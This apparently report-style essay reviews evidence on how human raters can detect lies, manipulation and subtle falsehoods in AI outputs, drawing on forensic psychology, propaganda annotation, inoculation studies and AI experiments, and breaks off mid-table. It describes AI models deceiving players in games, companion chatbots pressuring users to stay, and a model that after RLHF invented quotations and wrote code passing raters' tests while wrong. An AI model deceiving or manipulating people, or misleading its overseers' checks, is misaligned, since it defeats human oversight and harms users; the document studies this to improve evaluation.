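Courses in verbal content usually draw on one of two methods. The first, criteria-based content analysis, comes from forensic psychology, where experts often have to assess a witness's account of an alleged crime without any other evidence. It relies on the psychologist Udo Undeutsch's hypothesis that people describe events they have experienced differently from events they have made up. An honest witness can draw on memory, whereas a liar has to invent a story, remember it and extend it when questioned. Liars also worry more about how they appear.

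The full method has 19 criteria, and the more of them an account meets, the more likely it is to be true. Stanley and Webster (2019), in *A comparison of the effectiveness of two types of deceit detection training*, describe a shorter list of 14, including abundant detail, snatches of conversation, unexpected complications and irrelevant details. Some criteria treat apparent weaknesses as signs of honesty. Truthful witnesses correct themselves, admit that they have forgotten things and raise doubts about their own testimony, while liars avoid anything that might make them look unsure. A witness who says "he came in by the back door, no, the side door, and I can't remember if he had a bag" would gain credit for both the correction and the gap in memory.

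The other method, reality monitoring, began as a theory of how people tell their real memories from imagined ones. Real memories should contain more sights, sounds, places, times and feelings, and fewer traces of thinking, such as "I must have been tired, because I went straight to bed". Trained coders count these features in a transcript.

*Validity of Content-Based Techniques to Distinguish True and Fabricated Statements* (Oberlader, Naefgen and colleagues, 2016) combined 56 studies of the two methods. True statements scored an average of 1.03 standard deviations higher than fabricated ones, with no significant difference between the methods. If scores follow normal curves, a randomly chosen true statement would score higher than a randomly chosen fabricated one about 77% of the time. Trained coders agree well on most of the 19 criteria, according to Hauch's dissertation.

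These results are much better than the 54% that untrained people achieve, but the studies varied greatly, and the method has weaknesses. A true account of a simple event may meet few criteria, so a low score is not evidence of a lie. In some experiments, speakers' familiarity with an event influenced the scores more than whether they were telling the truth. The criteria have no agreed weights or threshold, so specialists warn against using them as a checklist. In forensic work, an expert also considers the witness's age and abilities, the complexity of the event and the way the interview was conducted.

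The 1.03 measures how well the scores separate two sets of statements, not how accurate a person becomes after learning the criteria. Stanley and Webster cite an earlier experiment in which people trained in the shortened method were right 55% of the time, compared with 47% for untrained people. The difference was statistically significant, but the trained group still did little better than chance.

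Their own experiment shows that learning the cues can fail to improve lie detection. They randomly assigned 148 adults aged 60 or over to a course on verbal cues, a course on facial expressions or no course. Before and after, participants watched videos of people lying or telling the truth about their opinions on topics such as euthanasia and labour unions. Both courses taught people to recognise the cues. Yet the people who studied verbal cues did not become better at detecting lies, and those who studied faces became worse. Only the untrained group improved, perhaps through practice. The verbal criteria were developed for accounts of events, so opinions may have been an unfair test. But a developer's raters will also judge many statements that are not about events.

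A simple instruction can even make people worse at detecting lies. In *Arabic within culture forensic interviews*, native speakers of Arabic judged an interviewee who was lying. Without special instructions, 43% detected the lie, compared with 23% of those told to look for detail, who also found the interviewee more believable. The result may depend on that particular liar, but people who have just learned that honest accounts are detailed may also trust a liar who supplies some detail.

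### Questioning the speaker

Hartwig and Bond advised making liars give more away, and interviewers try to do this by asking questions that liars find hard. For example, an interviewer may ask about details a liar is unlikely to have prepared, such as the layout of a room or how a trip was planned.

The evidence for this approach has been disputed. A meta-analysis by the psychologist Aldert Vrij and colleagues reported 71% accuracy with such techniques, compared with 56% for standard interviews. *Unanticipated questions can yield unanticipated outcomes in investigative interviews* recounts that Levine and colleagues then showed the analysis had combined two kinds of result. In some studies, people judged whether someone was lying, while other studies coded differences in the transcripts and used a statistical formula to classify the statements. The formulas reached 78% accuracy but people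 reached only 62%, so the questions did draw out useful information, but people used it poorly.

Some techniques help even less. In *A reverse order interview does not aid deception detection regarding intentions*, observers judged whether interviewees were lying about what they planned to do, and in one experiment they did worse than chance.

The best results come from interviews that check a claim against something the interviewer can find out. *Learning to Detect Deception from Evasive Answers and Inconsistencies across Repeated Interviews* tested lay people and police officers, who read transcripts of two interviews with the same suspect. Even readers given no instruction were right about 75% of the time. The paper describes how police might use this approach with a suspect who claims to have attended a public event. They would first ask known attendees what happened, then interview the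 suspect twice about details that almost everyone noticed. Evasive answers and contradictions would count against the suspect. The method would fail if honest attendees could not remember the details.

These readers did well because someone else had asked good questions and repeated them. A rater who reads a single conversation between a user and a model may also depend on someone else's questions. If the user never asked anything that would expose a lie, the rater has little evidence to judge by, whatever their training. Developers could let raters continue the conversation, or show them several conversations in which the model answers the same question.

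A model is easier to interview than a suspect in one respect, because a developer can start a new conversation in which the model has no record of its earlier answers and so cannot deliberately repeat them. However, contradictions are weaker evidence against a model than against a person, because chance affects the model's output.

### Whether the cues carry over to language models

Methods for detecting human lies depend on the reasons lying is hard for people, and many of those reasons do not apply to a model.

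| Sign of lying or honesty | Why it may work with people | Difficulty with a model |
|---|---|---|
| Nervousness | A liar fears being caught | A model has no body, and it can write in an anxious or a calm style in any answer |
| Rich detail | Memory supplies detail, while inventing it takes effort | A model can add sights and sounds to any account |
| Corrections and admitted doubts | Liars avoid seeming unsure | A model can use such phrases whether or not its answer is honest |
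| Conflict with evidence or earlier answers | A liar has to keep a false story consistent | The check still works, but honest models also make mistakes and contradict themselves |

Criteria-based content analysis and reality monitoring also use detail to try to separate experienced events from imagined ones. A model that correctly reports what a lease says isn't recalling something that happened to it, so both its true and false statements lack the kind of memory these methods look for. Most of the claims that raters check, such as a dose or a summary of a contract, are not eyewitness accounts either.

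Some evidence suggests that language models can stop people from using detail to detect lies. In *Effective faking of verbal deception detection with target-aligned adversarial attacks*, Kleinberg, Loconte and Verschuere (2025) found that judging statements by their detail gave people a small advantage with human-written lies, but none once a language model had reworded the lies for human readers.

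Cues in the wording may also fail when a deceptive text is mostly true. *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (2025) studied texts that count as deceptive because of what the writer believed. When the lies were embedded in factually accurate text, the linguistic signs commonly associated with deception had no significant relation to it. Automated detectors that had performed well on other data fell to nearly chance level. A skilful deceiver, human or artificial, would probably also embed lies in accurate text.

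### People who question a deceptive model

*RogueAI* (Candussio, Ballarin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people can identify a deceptive model by talking to it, using a detective game at an Italian science festival. Players read about an invented crime, such as an offensive email sent from a festival's account, and questioned two AI agents, knowing that exactly one had permission to deceive them. Both agents ran on GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, and each would answer up to four questions. The player then chose which agent to shut down.

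Over three days, players finished 415 games and picked the deceptive agent in 56.6% of them. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 54% for human lies because the players chose between two agents instead of judging single statements. A standard conversion gives a d-prime of about 0.24, close to the 0.20 for human lies. The players were thus roughly as bad at detecting a lying model as people are at detecting lying humans, even though they could ask questions and knew that one agent might be lying.

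Asking more questions did not clearly help. Players who asked all eight were right 56.4% of the time. Players who accused an agent directly did worse than those who didn't (50.6% against 60.2%), possibly because they had already made up their minds and the accusation gave the agent a chance to deny it convincingly. Asking about specific facts of the case did not help either. Candussio and colleagues suggest this was because both agents could draw on the shared facts equally well. The players also had no outside evidence, such as other witnesses' testimony, to check the answers against.

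Yet the deceptive agents did leave traces in their wording.

| Average per answer | Truthful agent | Deceptive agent |
|---|---|---|
| Number of words | 75.1 | 70.7 |
| Share of answers with a hedge such as "perhaps" | 16.6% | 29.8% |
| Questions put back to the player | 0.12 | 0.36 |

A statistical formula based on word counts, hedges, question marks and ellipses picked the deceptive agent in 75.6% of games. The most useful sign was how often an agent answered with a question. Choosing the agent that wrote fewer words would have been right 60.8% of the time, more often than the players were.

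The comparison is somewhat unfair to the players. The researchers fitted the formula to hundreds of games in which the deceptive agent was identified, then tested it on other games. The players had no training, and many were presumably playing for the first time. Still, the result is the reverse of Hartwig and Bond's diagnosis that people use more or less the right cues to judge human liars, but the cues are weak. This model's cues were fairly strong, and the players did not use them. According to the lens model, teaching people the right cues should help most in this situation.

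However, a course on human lies might teach raters the wrong cues. In Hauch's meta-analysis of word use in 44 studies, people who told the truth used slightly more words expressing uncertainty than liars did. Criteria-based content analysis likewise treats admitted doubts as a sign of truthfulness. But the deceptive agents in the game hedged more than the truthful ones, so an expert in human testimony might have trusted a deceptive agent because it hedged.

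### The language of models that play liars

Studies of the party game Werewolf, also known as Mafia, offer further evidence. A few players are secretly wolves, and the others try to find them through discussion and voting. In *Tells of a Lying Machine*, Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026) analysed 150 Chinese games among 12 language models, comparing ordinary wolves with ordinary villagers and excluding the special roles whose duties affect what they have to say.

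Three people who knew the game rated 392 of the models' statements without being told who had made them. They gave the wolves higher scores for emotional emphasis, presenting themselves as trustworthy, talking about themselves and defending themselves at excessive length. The difference was largest for excessive self-defence, on which wolves scored 0.42 points higher on a scale from 0 to 3, after adjustment for statement length and model. The raters agreed closely, with alphas between 0.87 and 0.96. People can evidently notice how the deceiving side talks when they know which features to look for.

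That is not the same as detecting lies, because nobody checked whether any statement was false and the raters did not have to guess who was a wolf. A wolf that other players suspect may defend itself at length while telling the truth. Five AI judges did have to guess who was a wolf, after seeing two labelled examples from each side. They were right 61% to 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

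The wolves also used more words of certainty and more words of uncertainty than the villagers, so a rater who had learned to associate lying with only one of these would have missed the other. Counting words could also mislead. The wolves' vocabulary seemed more emotional almost entirely because of a single Chinese word for "too", as in "too much of a coincidence", and the word counts bore little relation to how emotional the human raters found the statements.

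Models may also be better than people at hiding their role in such games. *Hidden in Plain Text* (2026) compared transcripts of Mafia games played by language models with those of games played by people. Predictions of who belonged to the mafia were consistently less accurate for the models' games.

In both kinds of game, the researchers gave the models a role that called for deception. A newer model, or one that deceives on its own initiative, might write differently. Neither Cui nor Candussio and colleagues compared psychologists, police officers or linguists with other people, so there is no direct evidence yet that any profession is better at spotting a model's lies.

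For training raters, examples of the model's own honest and dishonest answers would probably be more useful than a general course on human lying. Raters could judge each answer and then learn whether they were right. Such feedback had only a small effect in the studies of human lies, but it might have a larger effect where the cues are stronger. Alternatively, raters could record how often a model dodges a question or hedges, and a formula could use those records to classify the answers, since formulas used such signs better than people did in both the interview studies and the detective game.

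Either approach would need regular updating. The signs that gave away GPT-4.1 may not appear in another model, and a developer who trained a model on the raters' verdicts could remove those signs without making the model more honest.

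## Recognising manipulation: training in rhetoric and persuasion techniques

A rater who looks only for lies will miss manipulation that relies on true statements. Rhetoric, the study of persuasive language, has names for many of the ways speakers sway people without giving them good reasons. Someone trained in rhetoric can point to the words that do this, so a developer might expect them to be good at catching a manipulative model.

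### Techniques in a short AI reply

Suppose a woman asks an alarm company's chatbot whether to renew her £40-a-month monitoring contract. It replies, "Burglars are prowling your area, and break-ins rose by 50% last year. You can renew, or you can leave your family defenceless. Your children are counting on you."

A rater with rhetorical training would look for at least five techniques.

| Technique | Words in the reply | When the words would be fair |
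|---|---|---|
| Loaded language (words with strong emotional force) | "prowling" | Strangers have been trying doors at night |
| Appeal to fear (winning support by causing anxiety) | "Burglars", "defenceless" | Burglary is a serious risk there and monitoring reduces it |
| Selective evidence (leaving out facts that point the other way) | "rose by 50%" | The number of break-ins was already high |
| False dilemma (offering two options when there are more) | "You can renew, or…" | No cheaper alarm or better lock would do |
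| Appeal to guilt (suggesting that she would be failing someone) | "Your children are counting on you" | Their safety depends on this decision |

The rater can match words to techniques from the text alone. Judging whether the words are fair takes knowledge of local crime and of alarms, which a security consultant is more likely to have. Selective evidence is hard even to notice from the text, because the 50% rise looks like a good reason to renew unless the rater knows that break-ins went from two to three.

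Identifying a technique therefore doesn't settle whether its use was manipulative, meaning that it exploited a weakness instead of offering a reason. A fire service's chatbot might write: "The fire is racing towards your road. Leave now or you may die. Think of your children." This message also uses loaded language, two stark options, fear and a hint of guilt, but if the fire is real, the fear is a response to a good reason for leaving. If the alarm company deleted every emotive word from its reply and kept only the 50% figure, the reply would sound measured but still mislead.

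Published definitions of persuasion techniques are broad enough to cover innocent sentences. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Propaganda in News Articles* (Da San Martino, Yu and colleagues, 2019) defines 18 techniques for annotators. Its example of "bandwagon", the suggestion that everyone else is doing something, is a poll result: "Would you vote for Clinton as president? 57% say yes." Its examples of clichés that shut down thought include "better late than never". A chatbot could report that poll or use that phrase without manipulating anyone.

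### How consistently people label techniques

Da San Martino and colleagues set out to mark every use of these techniques in 451 news articles. In preliminary experiments, they noticed that average annotators were unlikely to recognise even clear propaganda when it matched their own beliefs. If this also applies to AI outputs, a rater who agrees with the political views in an output may be a poor judge of how it argues for them. The researchers also thought crowd workers would need too long to learn 18 techniques, so they hired a company of professional annotators.

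Two pairs of annotators each labelled about half of the articles. The members of a pair first worked independently, then met a third person to discuss every passage and settle the final labels. The work took 395 hours. To measure agreement, the researchers used gamma, which resembles alpha but also depends on which stretch of text each annotator marked. Before discussion, the pairs reached only 0.30 and 0.34 on where a technique occurred, and 0.24 and 0.28 when the technique's name also had to match.

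Naming the technique lowered agreement so little that confusing one technique with another cannot have been the main problem. More often, one annotator had overlooked a passage. After discussion, the teams kept 53% of the passages that only one person had marked, so a single trained annotator would have missed many real instances. They discarded the other 47%, including 69% of those marked by one particular annotator.

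The list of 18 techniques leaves out selective evidence because the researchers chose only techniques that a reader can judge from the article alone, without checking outside sources. Someone trained with such a list could become good at spotting "prowling" and still accept the 50% figure.

Annotators in later projects also had trouble with fine distinctions. *ProBel* (2026) used 23 techniques, and agreement between individual annotators and the final labels (gamma) was about 0.54 in both Arabic and English. In *Hybrid Annotation for Propaganda Detection* (2025), three annotators had to choose the single most important technique in each tweet. All three chose the same one for only 7.6% of tweets, partly because many tweets combined several techniques.

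*Fine-tuning with Hierarchical Prompting for Robust Propaganda Classification Across Annotation Schemas* (2026) compared labelling propaganda tweets by the writer's intent with labelling them by categories that were easier to apply. *When Agents Persuade* (2026), a study of rhetoric in AI-written propaganda, had people decide whether whole articles were propaganda. In *MentalManip*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024) studied manipulation between film characters. They recruited 17 students, preferring applicants with a background in psychology or linguistics, and three students read each dialogue.

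| Study | What annotators had to decide | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Da San Martino and colleagues | Where each technique occurs and which one it is | Gamma of 0.24 and 0.28 |
| *Fine-tuning with Hierarchical Prompting for Robust Propaganda Classification Across Annotation Schemas* | What a propaganda tweet is intended to do | Kappa of 0.31 |
| The same study | Which of the easier categories a propaganda tweet fits | Kappa of 0.59 |
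| Wang and colleagues | Whether a dialogue contains manipulation | Kappa of 0.60 |
| *When Agents Persuade* | Whether an article is propaganda | Kappa of 0.81 |

The rows use different statistics and materials, so small gaps between them mean little. Still, people seem to agree much more on whether a text is manipulative overall than on how it manipulates. Intent was again difficult to judge. Annotators who had to name a tweet's purpose often disagreed, despite clear guidelines, because several purposes were equally plausible.

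Plain nastiness can also be mistaken for manipulation. Wang and colleagues gave GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model of the time, 899 film dialogues that all three students had judged free of manipulation. It called 312 of them manipulative, and the researchers noticed that it tended to react to profanity and other toxicity. Today's models may do better, but a hurried person could make the same mistake. Emotional tone does little to distinguish manipulative dialogues from harmless ones. When the researchers used software to classify the main emotion in each dialogue, joy and anger were the most common in both groups.

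### Teaching people to spot manipulation

Much of the research on teaching these techniques comes from the study of misinformation. It draws on inoculation theory, which holds that seeing a weakened form of a misleading argument helps people resist the full-strength version later, as a vaccine prepares the body for a virus.

Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues (2022), in *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media*, made five short videos, each explaining one technique: emotionally manipulative language, incoherent arguments, false dilemmas, scapegoating, or attacks on a person instead of their argument. In six randomised experiments with 6,464 people and a field study with 22,632 YouTube users, the videos made people better at recognising the techniques, more confident about doing so, and better at telling trustworthy from untrustworthy content.

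Other researchers teach the techniques through games. The best known, *Bad News* and *Go Viral!*, expose players to common methods of producing misinformation. In early studies, people rated false news as less reliable or more manipulative after playing than before, and the researchers concluded that the games worked.

### More discerning or just more suspicious

In *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023) objected that most of these analyses had not separated discrimination from response bias. A player who distrusts everything after the game will rate false news as less reliable, even if they are no better at telling it from true news.

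Trust in false news can fall more than trust in true news even when people haven't become better at telling them apart. Suppose that people believe 93% of true posts and 50% of false ones before a game, and 84% and 31% afterwards. Belief in false posts has dropped by 19 percentage points and belief in true ones by only 9, but d-prime, which measures how well people distinguish the two, is about 1.5 both times. The players have become more suspicious of both kinds of post, and belief in true posts fell less only because it started near the top of the scale.

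Modirrousta-Galian and Higham reanalysed five published studies of the two games. They measured discrimination by how well people's ratings separated true from false items at every cut-off, which avoids some of the assumptions behind d-prime. This measure is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. In one study, 1,771 people rated how manipulative six posts were before and after playing *Go Viral!*. Their discrimination rose only from 0.89 to 0.90, while they became clearly more suspicious.

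The table shows the combined changes from before to after, in standard deviations.

| | Played *Bad News* or *Go Viral!* | Played *Tetris* or nothing | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.08 (not statistically significant) |
| Suspicion of all news | 0.57 | 0.16 | 0.41 |

The comparison groups improved slightly at telling true from false without any training, so researchers who don't include such a group could credit a game with gains it didn't cause. The choice of news items can also inflate the apparent gains. In one of the original studies, the true items were obviously true and the false ones ambiguous, so added suspicion had far more room to lower the ratings of false items, which made players seem more discerning.

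The main reply came from Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025), in *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*. They also used signal detection theory, but on 33 experiments with 37,025 participants. Both games and videos consistently helped people tell reliable news from unreliable news, and neither made people more suspicious overall. In *Helping people spot misinformation*, Stafford calls this "a direct rebuttal" of the earlier analysis.

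The reply draws on much more evidence, including the videos, which Modirrousta-Galian and Higham did not examine. Sander van der Linden and Stephan Lewandowsky, who co-wrote the reply, also helped create the videos, so a reanalysis by researchers with no stake in the training would be welcome. For now, the claim that inoculation teaches only suspicion looks too strong.

It is less clear how far the benefit extends. Appel, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological inoculation improves resilience to and reduces willingness to share vaccine misinformation*, report success with false claims about vaccines. *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries* reports a narrower benefit. An inoculation focused on accuracy made people slightly better at judging false statements that supported delaying climate action, but did not help with true statements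 or with false statements that supported climate action.

Wang, Phillips and colleagues (2025) point out in *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed* that most experiments ask people directly whether a post uses a technique, whereas in daily life people have to notice the technique unprompted while reading for some other purpose. This difference matters for raters. The researchers found that inoculation against emotional manipulation had only limited effects when they tested it in a social media feed.

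A developer who pays to train raters in persuasion techniques should probably also include questions about those techniques on the rating form. A rater asked "Does this reply appeal to fear?" is in much the same position as participants in the more successful experiments, while a rater who just picks the better of two replies is closer to someone scrolling through a feed.

These studies tested whether people could tell reliable news and social media posts from unreliable ones. A chatbot's reply can be factually reliable and still put unfair pressure on the user, so the gains may not fully carry over to rating AI outputs.

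### Learning by playing the part of a model

Another kind of course teaches people how language models work. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested LLMimic, a tutorial of about 15 minutes in which participants play the part of a model being trained.

The tutorial has three stages. Participants first predict the next word in a text, as a model does in its earliest training, and see how this can reproduce stereotypes and manipulative language. They then learn to answer questions by imitating examples, including by writing persuasive messages about losing weight. Finally, they choose between two acceptable replies, guided by a reward model, and see how a model can use emotional appeals and personal details to persuade. A score goes up or down after each choice.

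The researchers randomly assigned 274 American adults to the tutorial or to a video on the history of AI. Each participant then talked to one of three agents built on GPT-4o. One asked for a donation to Save the Children, and another tried to get money by any means, without naming a cause. The third helped participants book a hotel and favoured certain "featured" hotels. Persuasion counted as successful if the participant agreed to pay or chose a featured hotel.

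The tutorial reduced the odds of being persuaded by 42%. If half of the people without the tutorial had been persuaded, about 37% of those with it would have been. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from a 4% to a 65% reduction. Participants also knew they would not lose real money, so they may have behaved differently from people with something at stake.

It is doubtful that the tutorial made people better at recognising manipulation, because persuasion fell in all three situations, including the appeal for a real charity. Fan and colleagues accept that this looks like general resistance, but they also see signs of discernment. Among participants who agreed to pay, those who had taken the tutorial gave more to the charity than the others (an average of $71.81, compared with $62.54) and less to the agent with no cause ($43.18, compared with $60.82). These averages leave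 out everyone who refused, so they may reflect differences in who was persuaded.

The hotel results less clearly show discernment. People who had taken the tutorial rated the hotel agent as more truthful than the others did (6.17 out of 7 against 5.31). Yet an AI model that the researchers used to label the agents' sentences classified 23.2% of the hotel agent's as using biased information and 15% as appealing to scarcity. But the people who had taken the tutorial also found the agent more persuasive, which might mean that they noticed its attempts to persuade them.

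People can also become more resistant to persuasion with much less effort. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) tested a general warning that participants read before talking to a model that tried to change their views. One experiment also included a version that described the model's specific motives.

Raters' ability to identify a manipulative reply matters more than their ability to resist it, though greater resistance may be enough for a developer who wants to protect users. *AI Watchdog* (2026), an experiment with tools that help users defend themselves, measures the two separately, recording whether people notice a suspicious turn in the conversation and whether they then choose the option the assistant favours.

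### People's ratings of manipulation by AI

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) examined how six companion apps, whose chatbots act as friends or partners, reply when a user says goodbye. Two raters labelled the replies using six categories of manipulation. The most common category was "premature exit", which suggests that the user is leaving too soon. Others included pressure to respond and hints that the user would miss out by leaving.

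In the five apps that used such tactics, 374 of 1,000 replies contained at least one. The rate ranged from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz, and the sixth app, Flourish, used none. The two raters agreed almost perfectly, with alphas from 0.91 to 1.00, though the researchers counted only replies on which both raters agreed.

This is far better than the professional annotators did with news articles, and the task probably explains most of the difference. The news annotators searched articles of about 900 words for 18 techniques, while these raters read a short reply and had six options. The users had also just said they wanted to leave, so a rater could see that the chatbot was pushing against their wishes without guessing at its motives. In the alarm example, nobody knows in advance whether the woman should renew, so it is harder to tell pressure from good advice.

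The closest comparison of expert and lay raters on AI outputs is in the study of 10,101 people by Akbulut and colleagues. To check their AI judge, they collected human labels on whether a model's messages about public policy contained any of eight manipulative cues. Crowd workers gave 5,401 labels, and experts and the research team gave more. The experts were university professors who study manipulation, deception, persuasion and influence.

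On clear examples, the AI judge matched the professors' labels 94.8% of the time. The researchers then collected harder cases, mostly messages that an earlier version of the judge had flagged. On these, the judge matched ordinary raters' labels only 57.3% of the time, even though the raters worked from written definitions and examples.

Professors also labelled a small number of the harder cases. They agreed slightly with the AI judge (alpha = 0.15) and no better than chance with laypeople (alpha = −0.046). Akbulut and colleagues take this as a sign that the judge's labels reflected a more stable idea of manipulation than the laypeople's did.

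That conclusion needs caution, because 0.15 is itself very low. The sample was small and contained no obviously innocent messages, which makes a high alpha difficult to reach. Professors in these fields had also helped choose the eight cues, so they may have read the definitions as the researchers intended. No one checked the labels against an independent standard, such as whether a message's frightening claim was true. The result suggests that experts and laypeople judge borderline cases differently, but it can't show who judges them correctly.

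No study appears to have compared rhetoricians with other raters on AI outputs. The experts Akbulut and colleagues consulted about the cues came from psychology, sociology, political science and economics. So it is unknown whether a rhetorician would judge the alarm company's reply better than a security consultant or a careful generalist would.

A fair test would need both messages like the fire warning, which use strong techniques for good reasons, and calm messages that mislead. Otherwise, a rater could score well just by flagging every emotional sentence. The test could also vary what raters know. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), participants rate an AI agent's advice, learn its true objective and then rate the advice again. If rhetoricians outperformed generalists before learning the objective but not afterwards, a developer might do as well by telling generalists the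 objective as by hiring rhetoricians.

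## Finding subtle falsehoods: subject knowledge, time and access to evidence

The alarm company's claim that break-ins "rose by 50%" misleads only people who don't know that the number rose from two to three, which the wording doesn't reveal. Many subtle falsehoods can't be detected from their wording, so whether a rater finds them depends on what the rater knows, how much time they have and what other evidence they can check.

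Suppose a hospital pharmacist asks an assistant to check 40 patients' prescriptions against a dosing guideline. The assistant replies, "I went through all 40 records one by one. The guideline states that older patients 'need no adjustment'. Every dose is safe." Any of these sentences could be false and still read well. A pharmacologist might remember that one of the drugs builds up in patients with failing kidneys. Anyone with the guideline and enough time could look for the quoted words. But even a pharmacologist would need a record of the assistant's actions to tell whether it opened all 40 files.

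### How training made wrong answers more convincing

The programming experiment by Wen and colleagues was part of a larger study, which they describe as the first systematic study of models that learn to mislead people without anyone intending it. The rest of the study used reading comprehension questions. Each came with a passage of a little under 4,000 words (about 5,000 tokens) and two possible answers. The model chose an answer and argued for it. A rater, who could also see the passage, had three minutes to decide which answer was right.

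The researchers hired 45 raters for the reading task through Upwork. After a practice round, they dropped those who were very inaccurate, especially any who blindly agreed with the model. The 35 who remained were native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors or college students. To judge the programs, the researchers kept 10 of the 20 students they had hired. They had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. Raters in both tasks earned more money for correct verdicts and didn't know whether an output came from before or after RLHF.

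In the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models. One imitated people's verdicts on arguments about such passages, and the other imitated the general preferences of Chatbot Arena users.

| Task and reward | Wrong outputs that raters accepted, before and after RLHF | Raters' overall error rate, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
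| Reading, general reward | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

With the task-specific reward, raters ended up wrong 58.5% of the time, so they would have done better by tossing a coin.

Raters who accept more wrong outputs may just have become more trusting. The study's other figures make it possible to check. Approval counts every output that raters accept, right or wrong, while errors count the wrong outputs they accept and the right ones they reject. If the share of right outputs stays the same, then

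increase in wrong outputs accepted = (increase in approval + increase in errors) / 2.

For programs, raters' approval rose by 14.3 percentage points and their error rate by 14.4. In every 100 programs, they therefore accepted about 14 more wrong ones and about as many right ones as before. For reading with the task-specific reward, approval rose by 6.0 points and the error rate by 15.6, so raters accepted about 11 more wrong answers per 100 and about 5 fewer right ones. These figures are approximate because the share of right outputs changed slightly, but they suggest that raters became worse at telling right outputs from wrong ones.

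Lack of effort doesn't explain the raters' loss of accuracy. Raters in the reading task used their full three minutes both before and after RLHF, and the students spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests. Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of raters, depending on the task and reward, so the loss wasn't due to a few gullible people.

The raters' written reasons help explain what changed. The model invented evidence before and after training, but what it invented before training was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant. After training, it defended a wrong answer about open-access journals with a made-up quotation full of economic statistics. One rater responded, "Agree! statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct." The model also picked out real fragments of the passage that seemed to support a wrong answer, which could mislead even a rater who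 checked them.

The model's arguments also became more consistent. Before training, it sometimes switched from one answer to the other partway through an argument, which raters noticed. Afterwards, it tended to stick to its false conclusion, and the remaining flaws were subtler, such as a cause that didn't quite lead to the claimed effect.

After training, the programs were harder to read, with fewer separate functions and more tangled logic, so the students relied more on running tests. In one case, the program written before training passed 58.3% of the full set of tests, but its faults were easy to find. The one written after training passed only 26.8% of the full set, yet it passed every test the rater wrote. It was also less likely to contain the common mistakes that the students looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

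In all these cases, the raters relied on signs that often accompany errors, and training removed those signs but not the errors. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to rely on skilled readers, because teachers and editors are probably better than most people at noticing that an argument contradicts itself, but the trained model rarely made that mistake. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded the model for being right, its wrong outputs misled people far less often.

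The researchers acknowledge that they did not vary expertise, so the study can't show whether better-qualified raters would have resisted. Comparing the editors with the programmers wouldn't help either, because the two groups had different tasks and time limits.

The raters in the reading task may have needed more time rather than more training, though the evidence for this is indirect. The answer key came from panels of three to five people who read without a time limit, so careful readers could evidently find the answers. At 250 words a minute, a passage of that length takes about 15 minutes to read, five times as long as the raters had.

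### Whether this was ordinary training

Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll set out to build on this study but ended up disputing it in ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They found that the training code for the reading task cut each passage off after 482 tokens, which by an AI model's estimate made 86% to 88% of the questions impossible to answer. The reward model received only the question, the two answers and the argument, without any of the passage, so it could not reward correct answers. The model being trained usually could not find them either, which left it little to learn except how to sound convincing. When the critics reran the original training, the model gave the same letter, always A or always B, in about 98% of its answers.

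They then repeated the training with a newer model, complete passages and instructions to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed at about 50% in the original study. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, the model learned little. However, its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose, so the older model or its prompts may also have contributed to the original result.

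The critics repeated only one of the three set-ups and used no human raters. In the programming task, they found that the code had cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the model's programs, which may have encouraged dense code. Even so, they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect on programs.

Another version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, includes a reply from the original researchers. They argue that many companies also have to shorten inputs to save computing power. They withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate raters who don't have time to check a long document.

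The critics are right that the set-up was not typical, because a developer who wants correct answers would normally let the model read the text it has to answer questions about. The size of the effect in ordinary training therefore remains unknown. But the result for human raters still holds, because they had the passage and still accepted more wrong answers from a model that had learned mainly to persuade. The reply is also right that when real raters can't check a claim, they too can only reward the model for sounding right. The critics accept that optimising for human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead.

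### What subject knowledge adds

More time and better access to evidence don't always make up for a lack of subject knowledge. In GPQA (2023), a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, David Rein and colleagues compared people who had or were pursuing doctorates in the relevant field with skilled people from outside it. The experts answered 65% of the questions correctly, compared with 34% for the non-experts, who could search the web freely and spent more than half an hour per question on average. Guessing among the four options would give 25%.

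Those participants had to find the answers themselves, whereas a rater judges an answer that a model has already explained. An explanation can make checking easier, but in the reading experiment it also made wrong answers more convincing. The comparison therefore shows how much specialists know that is hard to find by searching, but it doesn't measure how much better they would be as raters.

*An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors in Scholarly Question-Answering* (2026) describes how domain experts check AI answers about scholarly papers. All of them compared the answers with the papers. One noticed an answer that overlooked the fact that two states exclude each other, a contradiction that readers would miss unless they knew the field. But when the system supplied full citations, only one expert in ten deliberately checked them, and the others found wrong citations by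 accident. Checking that a citation is real takes little subject knowledge, so a generalist with a checklist might have done better at this task.

Raters would also need more knowledge to catch some of recent models' physics mistakes than others. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) examines 45 questions that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol usually failed even after physicists had corrected the questions and the marking. The table gives an example of each common kind of mistake and a judgement of what a rater would need to notice it.

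| Mistake | Example | What a rater would need |
|---|---|---|
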